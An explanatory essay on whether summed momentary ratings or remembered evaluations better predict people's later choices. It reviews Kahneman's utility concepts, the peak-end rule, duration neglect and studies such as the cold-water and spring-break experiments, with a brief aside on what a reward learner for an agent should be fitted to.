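# Do summed momentary ratings or remembered evaluations better predict later choices?

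## Two ways to rate an experience, and the choice they are meant to predict

A momentary rating is a person's report, during an experience, of how good or bad it feels at that moment. A remembered evaluation is one overall judgment that the person gives after the experience has ended. From the 1990s on, psychologists collected both for the same films, medical examinations and holidays, and found that they often disagree. Much of this work comes from Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. When the two ratings favour different experiences, at most one of them can correctly predict which one the person will choose again.

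In *What to Do on Spring Break*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) followed 41 American university students through their spring break. Each student carried a handheld computer that beeped at seven random moments a day. At each beep, the students rated how much they were enjoying the break and how strongly they felt emotions such as happiness, calm, irritation and worry. About four weeks after the break, they answered the same questions from memory. They remembered both more enjoyment and more bad feeling than the average of their ratings during the break.

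Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the evaluation of events*, had already named this brightening in memory the "rosy view". The groups they followed included students on a three-week cycling tour of California. According to *Vacation*, an Association for Psychological Science magazine feature on this research, 5% of the cyclists expected to be disappointed, 61% said during the tour that they were, and as little as a week later only 11% remembered being disappointed.

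A remembered evaluation can also be lower than the momentary ratings would suggest. Ed Diener, a co-author of the spring-break study, told the same magazine about a family trip to Cancun. On the last morning, the hotel staff thought the family had left without paying and sent a man along a seventh-floor ledge into the room, where he met Diener's wife coming out of the shower. Diener described the trip as "probably 99 percent pleasant moments" but never wants to go back. The 99% is itself a guess from memory, since nobody prompted him for ratings during the trip, but a sum over the week would still come out high, while his remembered evaluation is low.

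### Instant, total, remembered and decision utility

The standard vocabulary for these differences comes from *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use the word for the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. *Back to Bentham* keeps both meanings and divides Bentham's further, giving four quantities to distinguish.

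Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels. Researchers usually measure it with a momentary rating, though they can also use bodily signs such as small changes in facial expression.

Total utility is instant utility added up over the whole episode. If $u(t)$ is the instant utility at time $t$ and the episode lasts from $0$ to $T$, then

$$U_{\text{total}} = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt.$$

Researchers compute this quantity, which nobody feels or reports, and the summed momentary rating is the practical estimate of it. Dividing the sum by $T$ gives the mean momentary rating, which does not grow with length alone. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference matters when experiences vary in length, as in the spring-break study, where holidays lasted from 4 to 11 days. Suppose that two travellers answer all seven beeps a day and both average one point above neutral. The ratings sum to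 28 for the traveller with 4 days and 77 for the traveller with 11, yet their means are identical. (Adding ratings makes sense only under certain conditions, including a fixed neutral point.) Wirtz and colleagues used the mean, so their study compares memory with average enjoyment and leaves open how well a sum would have predicted choices.

Remembered utility is the person's later judgment of the episode, which researchers measure by asking for a remembered evaluation. Decision utility is the weight the episode has in the person's choice, and researchers infer it from choices or from indirect signs such as how much the person would pay. Kahneman and colleagues also name predicted utility, a belief about how an outcome will feel. People who have never had an experience have only this belief to rely on when they choose.

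Economists argued that they could ignore utility in Bentham's sense because nobody can measure private feelings. They also argued that nobody needs to, because rational people who want good experiences will choose them, so their choices already contain all the information. If this second argument held, all these quantities would rank experiences in the same order, and it would not matter which one was used to predict choice. Kahneman and colleagues respond with a thought experiment about a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock each time he takes out the toast, but he forgets the shock by the next morning. He is therefore indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utility is equal even though the experiences they give him are very different.

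That patient is an extreme case, but the same reasoning applies to people with ordinary memories. When someone decides whether to repeat an experience, only the memory of it remains. Kahneman and colleagues therefore argue that remembered utility is the only kind that people can learn from their own experience to maximise. This is the main theoretical reason to expect remembered evaluations to predict choice better than summed ratings, but it does not prove that they do. People also choose on the basis of price, habit, advice, and facts such as how long something takes, and any of these can lead them to a choice that their memory of the experience would not favour.

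Kahneman and colleagues propose total utility as a measure of how good an episode was, not as a predictor of choice, and only for cases where someone has separately judged that pleasure and pain are the right standard. So even if remembered evaluations predict choices better, they are not necessarily the truer account of how the week went. In a talk covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, Kahneman called remembered utility a rather poor guide for predicting outcomes. That is consistent with memory predicting choices if "outcome" means how the next experience will feel and "choice" means whether the person goes.

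People also differ on whether they would rather be happy in the moment or in memory. Mogilner and Norton (2018), in *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, asked students two weeks before spring break to choose between a break that would feel happy from moment to moment and one they would feel happy looking back on. Of the 62 students in the control group, 74% chose moment-to-moment happiness. A different group, recruited online, split about evenly when asked the same question about the next hour of their lives.

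### What counts as choosing again

In studies meant to predict "choice", the word has at least four meanings, which differ in how much an answer commits the person who gives it.

The weakest measure of choice is a stated desire to repeat an experience. Five weeks after the holiday, Wirtz and colleagues asked their students, "Would you take this same vacation over again", on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Students could answer 7 without committing to another trip or giving up an alternative. The researchers describe the question as a stand-in for behaviour, note that other psychologists have found such stand-ins to have some validity, and recommend that later work measure what people do.

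A hypothetical choice is slightly more demanding, because the person has to give up one option to get another. Kahneman and his colleague Donald Redelmeier asked patients who had just had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, whether they would prefer another one or a barium enema, an X-ray examination of the bowel. Their answers had no consequences. Hypothetical answers can also change with details that should not matter. Mogilner and Norton showed some of their students the coming holiday on a calendar of the whole year, where a week looks short, and others the same week on a calendar of one month. The share who preferred happy moments was 60% with the year calendar and 77% with the month calendar.

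Another kind of choice is one that the person expects to be carried out. In the cold-water experiments that Kahneman and co-authors published in 1993, participants held a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 90, with the water warming slightly in the last 30 seconds of the longer trial. The experimenters had told them to expect three trials, and before the third they let each participant choose which of the first two to repeat. No third trial took place, but the participants did not know that when they chose. In the main experiment, 69% chose the longer trial.

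The strongest measure is recorded later behaviour, such as whether the patient comes back for another examination or the traveller books again. People's predictions about themselves can differ greatly from what they later do. In a study by the economist George Loewenstein and two colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science feature, patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted that a year later they would be travelling 27 days a year. A year after the operation, they reported 11. The case is only suggestive, because the patients were predicting travel in general rather than whether they would want to repeat a known trip, and the 11 days are also self-reported. Kahneman and colleagues cite similar laboratory work, in which people failed to predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption.

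People's preferences can depend heavily on the kind of choice they face. In unpublished experiments, Kahneman and colleagues gave people side-by-side descriptions of a shorter and a longer painful trial and asked which they would take. Almost everyone chose the shorter. A researcher who relied on that hypothetical choice would have wrongly predicted what most participants chose in the cold-water experiment. Besides the difference in stakes, people given descriptions could see both trials at once, while people who had put their hands in cold water were comparing two memories. I think this second difference probably explains most of the gap, since nobody needs a real threat of cold water to notice that 90 seconds is longer than 60, but the comparison cannot separate the two.

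How a study measures the later choice can also favour one of the two ratings. A remembered evaluation and a stated desire to repeat are similar measures, because the same person gives both after the event, each as a single overall answer on a short scale. Some of their agreement may come from this similarity and would disappear if the outcome were a booking. Ratings prompted by beeps during the holiday don't have this advantage. However, Wirtz and colleagues reasonably point out that the average of dozens of these ratings is far more reliable than one short questionnaire, which should have favoured the momentary ratings.

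Later behaviour avoids this problem, but it also depends on things other than how people rated the experience, such as money, companions, a doctor's orders or the wish to see somewhere new. In the spring-break study, 31 of the 41 students were visiting their destination for the first time, and a student who loved Florida might still go to Europe the next year. The researchers tried to remove the effect of wanting to go somewhere new by asking the students to answer as if they had not just been there. A count of actual return trips would have included that effect. So although recorded behaviour is the best evidence of what people do, it shows less clearly what they thought of the experience.

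### What it means to predict better

Suppose a researcher has a momentary measure $M$, a remembered evaluation $R$ and a measure of choice $C$ for each of many people. The claim that $R$ predicts $C$ better than $M$ does can mean several things.

Saying that $R$ predicts $C$ better can mean that $R$ has the stronger correlation with $C$. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In the spring-break study, the correlation with the desire to repeat the holiday was weakest for the students' predictions, stronger for their momentary ratings, and strongest for their memories. This establishes only a ranking, since momentary ratings also predicted the desire, but less well than memories did.

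It can mean that $R$ still helps once $M$ is known, while $M$ adds nothing once $R$ is known. To test this, the researcher puts both into one equation and looks at the weight each receives. With all three variables on a standard scale, the weight on the momentary measure is

$$\beta_M = \frac{r_{MC} - r_{RC}\,r_{MR}}{1 - r_{MR}^2},$$

where $r_{MC}$ is the correlation between $M$ and $C$, and so on. Take some invented numbers: $M$ correlates 0.5 with choice, $R$ correlates 0.7 with choice, and the two correlate 0.7 with each other. Then $\beta_M$ is about 0.02, and the matching weight on $R$ is about 0.69. A measure with a respectable correlation of 0.5 has almost nothing of its own to contribute.

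Wirtz and colleagues found this pattern with a path analysis, a set of such equations that traces which variables lead to which others. Only the remembered evaluation had a direct link to the desire to repeat the holiday. The holiday itself still mattered through what the students remembered, since momentary ratings were closely tied to memories, and memories to the desire. But 41 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis, so a link that is not statistically significant may be zero or may just be too small to detect.

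It can also mean that $R$ predicts the choice correctly where the two disagree. This is the most direct test, but it needs cases in which the summed ratings favour one experience and the memory favours the other. Such cases rarely arise by chance, so experimenters build them. In the cold-water experiments, the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and then 30 seconds more, so its sum was bound to be worse. Its milder ending could still leave a better memory, because remembered evaluations follow the worst moment and the last one (the peak-end rule). Wirtz and colleagues also write that memory, rather than the momentary ratings, predicted the desire when the two records differed, but they infer this from the path analysis and did not separately examine the students whose records conflicted.

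Even if remembered evaluations predict the choice correctly every time they disagree with summed ratings, their practical advantage can be small. For example, if the two agree on 95 of 100 pairs of experiences, remembered evaluations would correctly predict only five more choices than summed ratings.

The designs also differ in what they compare. The spring-break study tests whether students who remember their holiday more fondly have a stronger desire to repeat it than other students have to repeat theirs, while the cold-water experiments compare two experiences within one person. Someone deciding where to go next year is also comparing options for themselves, so a correlation across people is only indirect evidence about that choice.

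### Reward learners

Anyone who builds a reward learner faces the same disagreement. A reward learner is a program that infers from people's ratings, comparisons or choices a numerical reward for an agent to maximise. An agent is a program that takes actions, and engineers learn its reward from people when they cannot specify the goal themselves. Imagine an agent that books holidays for Ed Diener. If the learner fits ratings that he gave hour by hour in Cancun, it will score Cancun highly, and the agent will send him back. If it fits his judgment a month later, the agent will book somewhere else. If it fits his bookings, it will also learn to avoid Cancun, but it will pick up the effects of flight prices and the school calendar on his plans too. The program cannot infer from the data which of these its designers intended, so they have to decide before they collect it.

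## How momentary ratings are collected and summed

Researchers collect momentary ratings by repeating one question throughout an experience. The person answers with a number or moves a pointer along a scale. Some scales run in one direction, for example from no pain to intolerable pain, while others run from very unpleasant through neutral to very pleasant. To compare these ratings with a remembered evaluation, researchers first have to combine them into one number.

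Ratings can be collected continuously or at intervals. In a 1993 experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people watched short plotless films and moved a sliding knob throughout to show how they felt. Colonoscopy patients in a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. The spring-break students gave ratings when beeped at random moments, which keeps the average free of bias but leaves long gaps. With seven beeps in a 16-hour waking day, each rating represents more than two hours, and a short event like the man on the ledge in Cancun would probably fall between beeps.

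Continuous ratings also have gaps. In Ariely's *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998), people rated the pain in a finger by moving a cursor that always started in the middle of the scale. They needed a few seconds to reach the level they meant to report, so Ariely discarded the first four seconds of every record, which was 40% of the experience in the shortest trials.

Measuring bodily signs would avoid having to ask people how they feel. But Broekharst, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation*, point out that these signs come in different units, which are hard to convert into one scale of good and bad.

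### The sum and the mean

Each reading stands for a stretch of time. If $u(t_i)$ is the rating at time $t_i$ and $\Delta t_i$ is the length of the stretch it stands for, the summed momentary rating is

$$U = \sum_i u(t_i)\,\Delta t_i,$$

and the mean momentary rating is $U/T$, where $T$ is the duration of the whole experience. The factor $\Delta t_i$ is easy to forget. A researcher who simply added up the numbers would double a patient's total by asking every 30 seconds instead of every minute.

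The table shows two invented examinations, with pain rated from 0 to 10 once a minute. Higher numbers mean worse pain.

| Examination | Rating in each minute | $T$ | $U$ | $U/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4, 6, 8 | 3 minutes | 18 | 6.0 |
| Long | 4, 6, 8, 3, 3 | 5 minutes | 24 | 4.8 |

The long examination contains all of the short one plus two minutes of milder pain, so its summed pain is higher but its mean pain is lower. This happens whenever the added stretch is painful but less painful than the average so far. The mean therefore violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that extra pain can only make an episode worse. A remembered evaluation can violate it in the same way, so the mean and the memory may both rank the longer episode as better when the sum ranks it as worse.

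Whether ratings are summed or averaged matters when experiences differ in length, yet several well-known studies, including the spring-break one, did not use the sum. Ariely's best-fitting model also contains the mean, although he discusses it as the "area under the pain curve", which is the sum. For the film and colonoscopy studies, Kahneman and colleagues report how well the peak-end average and the duration predicted memory, but not how well the sum did. When a study finds that memory predicts better than "momentary experience", the momentary measure is often the mean.

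For experiences that nobody rated at the time, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people afterwards, in separate questions, how long the experience lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers gives an estimate of the sum that accounts for duration but still depends on memory.

### When ratings may be added

Kahneman and colleagues also worked out when a sum is the right way to score an episode. They start from the utility profile, which is the record of how good or bad each moment was, and imagine someone who knows the whole profile and judges which of two episodes was better overall. They require three things of these judgments:

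- Attaching a stretch of neutral time, neither good nor bad, leaves an episode's total utility unchanged.
- Raising the instant utility of any moment never lowers the total.
- If one stretch is better than another, an episode containing it is better than the same episode with the other stretch in its place, whatever comes before or after. This is separability.

Temporal monotonicity follows from the conditions on neutral time and on raising single moments, so it need not be assumed separately. Adding a neutral minute to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged, and making that minute painful cannot raise the total. The mean violates the neutral-time condition, because adding two painless minutes to the end of the short examination would cut its mean pain rating from 6 to 3.6 while leaving the sum at 18.

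Together with a technical assumption of continuity, the three conditions hold exactly when there is a function $v$, with $v(0)=0$ and never decreasing, such that episodes rank in the order of

$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt.$$

The proof divides time into $n$ equal intervals, at least three, and considers profiles that stay at one level $x_i$ within each interval. Given separability, a 1968 result by the economist W. M. Gorman implies that the total can be written as $V_1(x_1)+\dots+V_n(x_n)$. Since neutral time changes nothing, an interval at level $x$ surrounded by neutral time has the same value wherever it falls, so the $V_i$ are all the same function. Dividing that function by the length of an interval gives $v$, a value per unit of time, and taking ever shorter intervals extends the result to every profile. The total therefore depends only on how much time is spent at each level, regardless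 of order.

The integral contains $v(u)$ rather than $u$ because the theorem requires only that ratings put moments in the right order and mark the neutral point correctly. The function $v$ converts the ratings into amounts that can be added. Adding the raw ratings requires the stronger condition that raising the ratings of two episodes by the same amount, for the same length of time, never changes which one is better. Under this condition, a stretch at level $x$ followed by an equally long stretch at $\varepsilon$ is as good as one at $x+\varepsilon$ followed by neutral time. This gives $v(x)+v(\varepsilon)=v(x+\varepsilon)$, so $v$ is linear.

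### Where ordinary ratings fall short

Ordinary 0–10 ratings do not necessarily measure pain in units that can be summed over time. A patient who answers 6 is in more pain than when she answered 3, but she may not mean that one minute at 6 is as bad as two minutes at 3. To find $v$, the rescaled value of each rating, somebody has to compare intensities with durations. The economist Ivan Mitrouchev gives an example in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023), in which one minute at a pain of 5 is judged as bad as two minutes at 3. If 3 keeps its value, 5 has to become 6. This can change which of two episodes counts as worse. Seven minutes at 3 have a higher raw sum than four minutes at 5 (21 against 20), but after rescaling the four minutes at 5 have the higher sum (24 against 21).

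Ignoring the neutral point when summing ratings can cause larger errors. Suppose travellers rate each day from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Three slightly pleasant days at 5 add up to 15, and six slightly unpleasant days at 3 add up to 18, so the unpleasant holiday scores higher. Subtracting 4 from each rating first gives totals of +3 and −6. The mean avoids this mistake because subtracting a constant from every rating lowers all means equally, which is a practical reason to prefer it when a scale has no clear neutral point.

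Some comparisons are not affected by these doubts. If one episode contains everything in another plus some further pain, its total is no better under any permissible $v$. The cold-water experiments have this structure, provided that the first 60 seconds hurt equally in both trials, so their conclusion about the sum does not depend on how participants used the scale. A comparison of two holidays may depend on it.

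Comparing sums across people also requires assuming that different people use the numbers in the same way. Kahneman and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence from psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. Loudness, sweetness and the pain of electric shocks rise with the stimulus in much the same way from person to person.

### Objections and replies

Kahneman and colleagues argue that separability applies to moments of feeling and not to events, so changing the order of events can change the total without violating it. In Mitrouchev's example, a man who plays football and then drinks a beer rates the match 6 and the beer 7, a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the match, on a full stomach, −3, a total of 2. Kahneman and colleagues give a similar example, in which the appeal of an afternoon walk depends on whether someone spent the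 morning playing tennis or at a computer. In both cases, each rating already includes the effects of what came before.

The reply works, but it makes ratings less useful. An event's rating depends on the schedule it belongs to, so a researcher cannot reuse it in a different schedule. The total for a day that begins with beer has to come from ratings made on such a day. Mitrouchev would restrict separability to episodes far enough apart not to affect each other. The theorem does not need this restriction, but it is sensible for anyone who wants to reuse ratings.

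He also doubts that every minute should count equally. He imagines a worker who rates getting up for work −2 and playing with his cat in the evening 7. If unpleasant time matters more to this man, he may reasonably refuse to repeat a day whose raw sum is positive. The function $v$ can represent this preference, since it may be steeper below zero than above, but it cannot represent caring more about mornings than evenings, or more about how a day ends. Kahneman and colleagues answer that total utility is not judged from any particular date, so no moment is nearer or more important than another. Mitrouchev supports them with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit that a man who did not care about pain on future Tuesdays would be irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to disregard pain. This argument is persuasive about how to judge an episode's quality, but it is little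 help in predicting choices, because people can act on a weighting they could not justify.

Another worry is that the neutral point drifts. Someone who becomes able to afford caviar may rate tuna lower than before. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to putting each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other. After a while both hands feel neither hot nor cold, so the temperature that feels neutral has changed but the neutral feeling has not. Mitrouchev accepts this argument for short experiments, which leave no time for lasting adaptation, but is less confident about longer stretches of life.

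The ratings must also cover everything the person feels. Colonoscopy patients reported discomfort, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. A guest who rates her happiness at a party may consider only the party and leave out the medical result she is waiting for. Kahneman's *Objective happiness* (1999) still gives each moment a single value between good and bad, which Mitrouchev quotes him as calling a "tolerable oversimplification".

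Even with complete ratings, a researcher must decide when an episode starts and ends. People look forward to a holiday and remember it for years, and they could rate those feelings too. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by treating a safari and the slide shows afterwards as one extended outcome. But there is no obvious place to stop, and if an episode changes the rest of someone's life, its total isn't complete until that person dies. This is a serious problem for using the sum to measure how good an episode was, which is a separate debate, but a less serious one for prediction. A researcher can use the same window for every episode, such as departure to return, and test whether the sum within it predicts what people choose.

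### Does rating an experience change the memory of it?

Studies that compare momentary ratings with remembered evaluations usually collect both from the same people, and giving the momentary ratings might alter the later judgment. Ariely tested this by placing one finger of each of 40 people in a vise and setting the pressure relative to that person's pain threshold. The pressure followed one of seven patterns, such as steady, rising or falling, for 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Everyone went through all 21 combinations twice, once rating the pain continuously and once not, and judged the overall pain after each trial.

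Rating continuously during the trial did not change people's later judgments on average, but it reduced the effect of the pressure pattern. On a standardised scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, people who had not rated during the trial gave rising pressure 58.9 and falling pressure 48.3, a gap of 10.6 points. People who had rated gave 55.2 and 51.4, a gap of 3.8. Continuous rating also reduced the effect of duration. Ariely concludes that people drew on the ratings they had just given, which pulled their later judgments towards the mean of those ratings. He could not tell whether the memory itself had changed or only the number people reported.

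He also tested whether people add up their pain. One model multiplied the time spent at each level of momentary rating by a weight estimated from the data, which is close to fitting $v$. When people had rated continuously, a version with seven weights explained 45% of the variation in their later judgments. A rival model with seven predictors, including the peak, the final rating and the rate of change, explained 68%. Without continuous rating, the figures were lower, at 16% and 38%, partly because the momentary ratings had to come from the other block of trials.

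The weights for the mildest pain were negative in both conditions, so extra seconds of mild pain went with a lower overall judgment. Averaging pain could produce this, but adding it up could not. The averaging may come partly from asking people for continuous ratings. In the rival model, a higher mean rating went with a higher overall judgment after continuous rating, but with a slightly lower one without it.

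Kahneman and colleagues, by contrast, report that momentary rating had little or no effect on later evaluations in the film, cold-water and colonoscopy studies. When they repeated the cold-water experiment with 37 new people who gave no ratings during the trials, 65% chose to repeat the longer trial, compared with 69% of the original 32. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The colonoscopy study gives better evidence that rating had little effect. For 53 patients who gave no ratings, an observer estimated their discomfort every minute, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated 0.71 with the patients' later judgments, compared with 0.67 for patients who rated themselves. The link between the peak-end average and memory therefore does not seem to depend on patients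 rating themselves. Ariely's result is a greater concern for the mean, because continuous rating strengthened the mean's link with memory.

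## How a remembered evaluation is formed

To judge an experience after it has ended, people have to reduce many moments to one evaluation. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes two ways they might do this. Under temporal integration, people add up how every moment felt, so their judgment follows the summed momentary rating. Under weighted averaging, each moment has a weight, and the weights add up to one however long the episode lasts, so extra minutes dilute the earlier ones instead of adding to them. Fredrickson and Kahneman compare integration to playing back a film, which takes time to watch, and averaging to looking at a few photographs, which don't record time. They favour a version of averaging in which most moments have a weight of zero.

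### The peak-end rule

The peak-end rule keeps two moments. Let $P$ be the most extreme momentary rating in an episode, $E$ the rating at its end and $R$ the remembered evaluation. Then

$$R \approx a + w_P P + w_E E,$$

where the constant $a$ allows for differences between the two rating scales. Researchers often take $E$ as the average over a short final stretch, such as the last ten seconds of a film. Many of them also give the peak and the end equal weight. Nothing in the idea requires this, and a researcher can instead estimate the weights by finding the values that bring the formula closest to the judgments people gave. Duration does not appear in the formula. To check that it can be left out, a researcher adds a term $w_T T$ and estimates that weight too. Duration neglect means that $w_T$ is close to zero.

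Fredrickson and Kahneman describe a 1992 experiment in which Varey and Kahneman asked people to judge how bad an unpleasant episode, such as standing in an uncomfortable position or listening to a loud drill, had been for someone else. Participants saw a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that the person had supposedly given every five minutes. One series was 2-5-8 and another was 2-5-8-4. The table compares three ways of scoring these two series.

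| Score | 2-5-8 (15 minutes) | 2-5-8-4 (20 minutes) | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (rating × minutes) | 75 | 95 | 2-5-8-4 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.75 | 2-5-8 |
| Peak-end average | 8 | 6 | 2-5-8 |

Participants reliably judged 2-5-8-4 to be less bad than 2-5-8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort. With the weights left open, the formula gives $8w_P + 8w_E$ for the short series and $8w_P + 4w_E$ for the long one. The difference is $4w_E$, so any positive $w_E$ produces the observed order, and this pair cannot show how large $w_E$ is. The result is also consistent with people judging by the mean, which falls from 5 to 4.75 when the 4 is added.

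The stronger evidence for peak and end comes from the whole set of series, which lasted from 15 to 35 minutes. The average of peak and end accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgments, and duration accounted for only 3% more. The fit is probably so close because people who read a short list of numbers have little else to base a judgment on. They had not lived through the episodes, so the experiment shows how people judge a record of an experience rather than how they remember one.

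### Film clips and duration neglect

Fredrickson and Kahneman tested people's memory of their own experience by showing film clips to 32 students in Berkeley. Six of the test clips were pleasant, including one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six were aversive, including a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a version about three times as long. The clips had no plot, so the longer version showed more of the same. Students moved the sliding knob throughout each clip, then marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

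Tripling the clips' length changed these judgments little. The average mark rose from 55 to 65 millimetres for aversive clips, and from 50 to 53 for pleasant clips, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers also correlated each student's overall judgments with several features of the clips. The table gives the average correlations across students.

| Feature of the clip | Pleasant clips | Aversive clips |
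|---|---|---|
| Peak rating | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End rating | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end combined | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, with peak and end held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Duration did affect overall judgments of the aversive clips, but through the momentary ratings. The students found the images harder to bear as a clip went on, so longer clips had worse peaks and worse endings. With peak and end held constant, duration explained almost nothing more. Fredrickson and Kahneman treat these near-zero figures with caution, because a longer clip gives more opportunities for an extreme rating, so the peak can absorb part of the effect of length. They put more trust in the finding that duration correlated 0.41 with the peak rating of aversive clips and only 0.26 with the overall judgment. If people judged a clip by adding up its moments, duration should have correlated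 more strongly with the overall judgment than with the peak.

The clip of waves breaking on a beach is a small counterpart to the 2-5-8-4 sequence. The students' average momentary rating stayed positive until the end of the long version, yet they rated it lower overall than the short one (45 against 51). Only 16 students saw each version, so the difference could be noise, but summing the positive momentary ratings could not produce a lower score for the longer version.

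The students noticed that the long clips lasted longer, but they underestimated the difference, judging them to be about twice as long as the short ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore explain duration neglect by attention, arguing that people who look back on an episode think first of its striking moments and leave out its length, even though they could report it if asked. The researchers suppose that drawing attention to time would weaken the effect.

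The film data also show why the weights are worth estimating. Peak and end ratings correlated 0.69 with each other for pleasant clips and 0.91 for aversive ones. Applying the earlier formula for $\beta$ to the average correlations gives rough standardised weights of 0.55 on the peak and 0.32 on the end for pleasant clips. For aversive clips, the weight on the peak is about 0.9 and the weight on the end is slightly below zero. These weights are only approximate because they come from averages across students, and the effects of two measures that correlate at 0.91 are hard to separate. Still, the researchers' own analysis also showed that the end added nothing for the aversive clips once the peak was known.

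### Why the mean predicts memory about as well

Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated each clip's mean rating, but set it aside because it offered no new information. Later researchers compared it with peak and end more often. The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes. Peak and end together correlated 0.581 with the remembered evaluation (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), and the mean did about as well. The first moment, the least intense moment, the trend and the variability of the ratings all had weaker effects, and the effect of duration was "essentially nil".

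A correlation of 0.581 means that peak and end account for about a third of the variation in remembered evaluations, far below the 94% for Varey and Kahneman's series. This is still a large effect by the standards of psychology.

The tie between the mean and the peak-end average is not very surprising, because the two tend to rise and fall together. If someone's pain stays at level $u$ for $T$ minutes, the mean, peak and end are all $u$, while the sum is $uT$. Real episodes vary more than this, but each moment still tends to resemble the one before it. People also use scales differently, and someone who gives high numbers throughout will have a high peak, end and mean. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof-like result that the peak-end rule and simple averaging coincide when people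 differ from each other and feelings persist over time.

Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, describe an earlier study by Rozin and colleagues in which listeners rated the intensity of their feelings during short pieces of music and again afterwards. The remembered intensity correlated 0.82 with the peak momentary rating, 0.81 with the peak-end average and 0.80 with the mean. These correlations are too close to show which of the three measures best predicts remembered intensity.

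An average of an episode's moments, whether all of them or only two, leaves out how long the episode lasted. The meta-analysis therefore gives strong support to duration neglect and weaker support to the claim that people evaluate an episode from only two moments. The large disagreement in predicted choices is between remembered evaluations and summed momentary ratings.

### Experiences for which the rule does poorly

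Most of the early evidence came from unpleasant episodes and from episodes in which one kind of feeling rose and fell. Results for pleasant and mixed experiences have been less consistent.

In a 2008 study, Do, Rupert and Wolford gave trick-or-treating children either a chocolate bar or a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum. Those who also got the gum were less satisfied, as if the weaker ending had lowered their opinion of the whole gift. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, calculated that the 2008 study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They ran three larger experiments with a total of 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, people received a Mars bar, a lollipop or both, and rated their satisfaction on a 7-point scale whose lowest point was neutral.

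People who got the Mars bar alone gave an average rating of 5.72, and those who got a lollipop after it gave 5.76. The lollipop alone scored 4.53, so an equal average of peak and end would have put the second group near 5.1. Mah and Bernstein calculated that the data favoured no peak-end effect over a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. A sum also fails to predict the result, because an extra sweet that people liked should have raised the rating and did not. People seem to have judged the gift by its best item, which is the peak-end formula with no weight on the end. However, receiving sweets takes seconds, and people rated them on the spot without eating them. The experiment is good evidence against the candy effect, but we can learn little from it about how people remember a pleasant afternoon.

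Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, studied a more complex experience. Forty students in Tilburg watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes in which the viewer is an android that is brought to life and later has its mind deleted. Afterwards, each student retold the story, rated how the film had made them feel overall, and then rated each segment of their own retelling. Straight after the film, the most positive segment explained 41.9% of the variation in overall ratings, and the average across segments explained 29.3%. About a week later, the average explained 46.2%, the combination of peak and end 29.1%, and the peak 24.2%. The ending on its own was not a significant predictor at either time.

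Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule does not extend to rich experiences, but their design may make the average segment rating look like a better predictor than if students had rated the film as they watched. The students rated the segments from memory after giving an overall judgment, which may have pulled the segment ratings towards it. The researchers also counted the most positive segment as the peak, whereas Fredrickson and Kahneman used the most extreme rating in either direction. On a scale with 5 as neutral, the students' best segment averaged 7.3 and their worst 2.4, so the most extreme moment was probably a bad one for many of them. With 40 people, the gaps between these percentages are uncertain.

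Experiments with music and pictures support the same conclusion without these problems of reconstruction. Schäfer and colleagues played 11 complete, unfamiliar songs to 54 students, who rated the intensity of their emotions throughout. Their later judgments followed mainly the average of these ratings, although peaks and endings also contributed. Lim and colleagues showed 66 men short sequences of photographs of women, each for 1.3 seconds, and asked how satisfied they were with the sequence. The average again predicted satisfaction better than the peak-end rule did, although the peak and end were also predictive. Because every picture was shown for the same length of time, this experiment could not test the effect of exposure time.

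A small recent study, Xie and Li's *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (2026), found the opposite pattern. In it, 32 Chinese students learned either four or eight words with a vocabulary app. Their overall judgments correlated 0.761 with the average of the peak and end pages and only 0.314 with the average of all pages. Learning eight words rather than four made no significant difference, but groups of 16 are too small to reliably detect anything except a large effect, and the longer task was also more work. Here too, the students rated the pages afterwards, while watching a replay of the screen.

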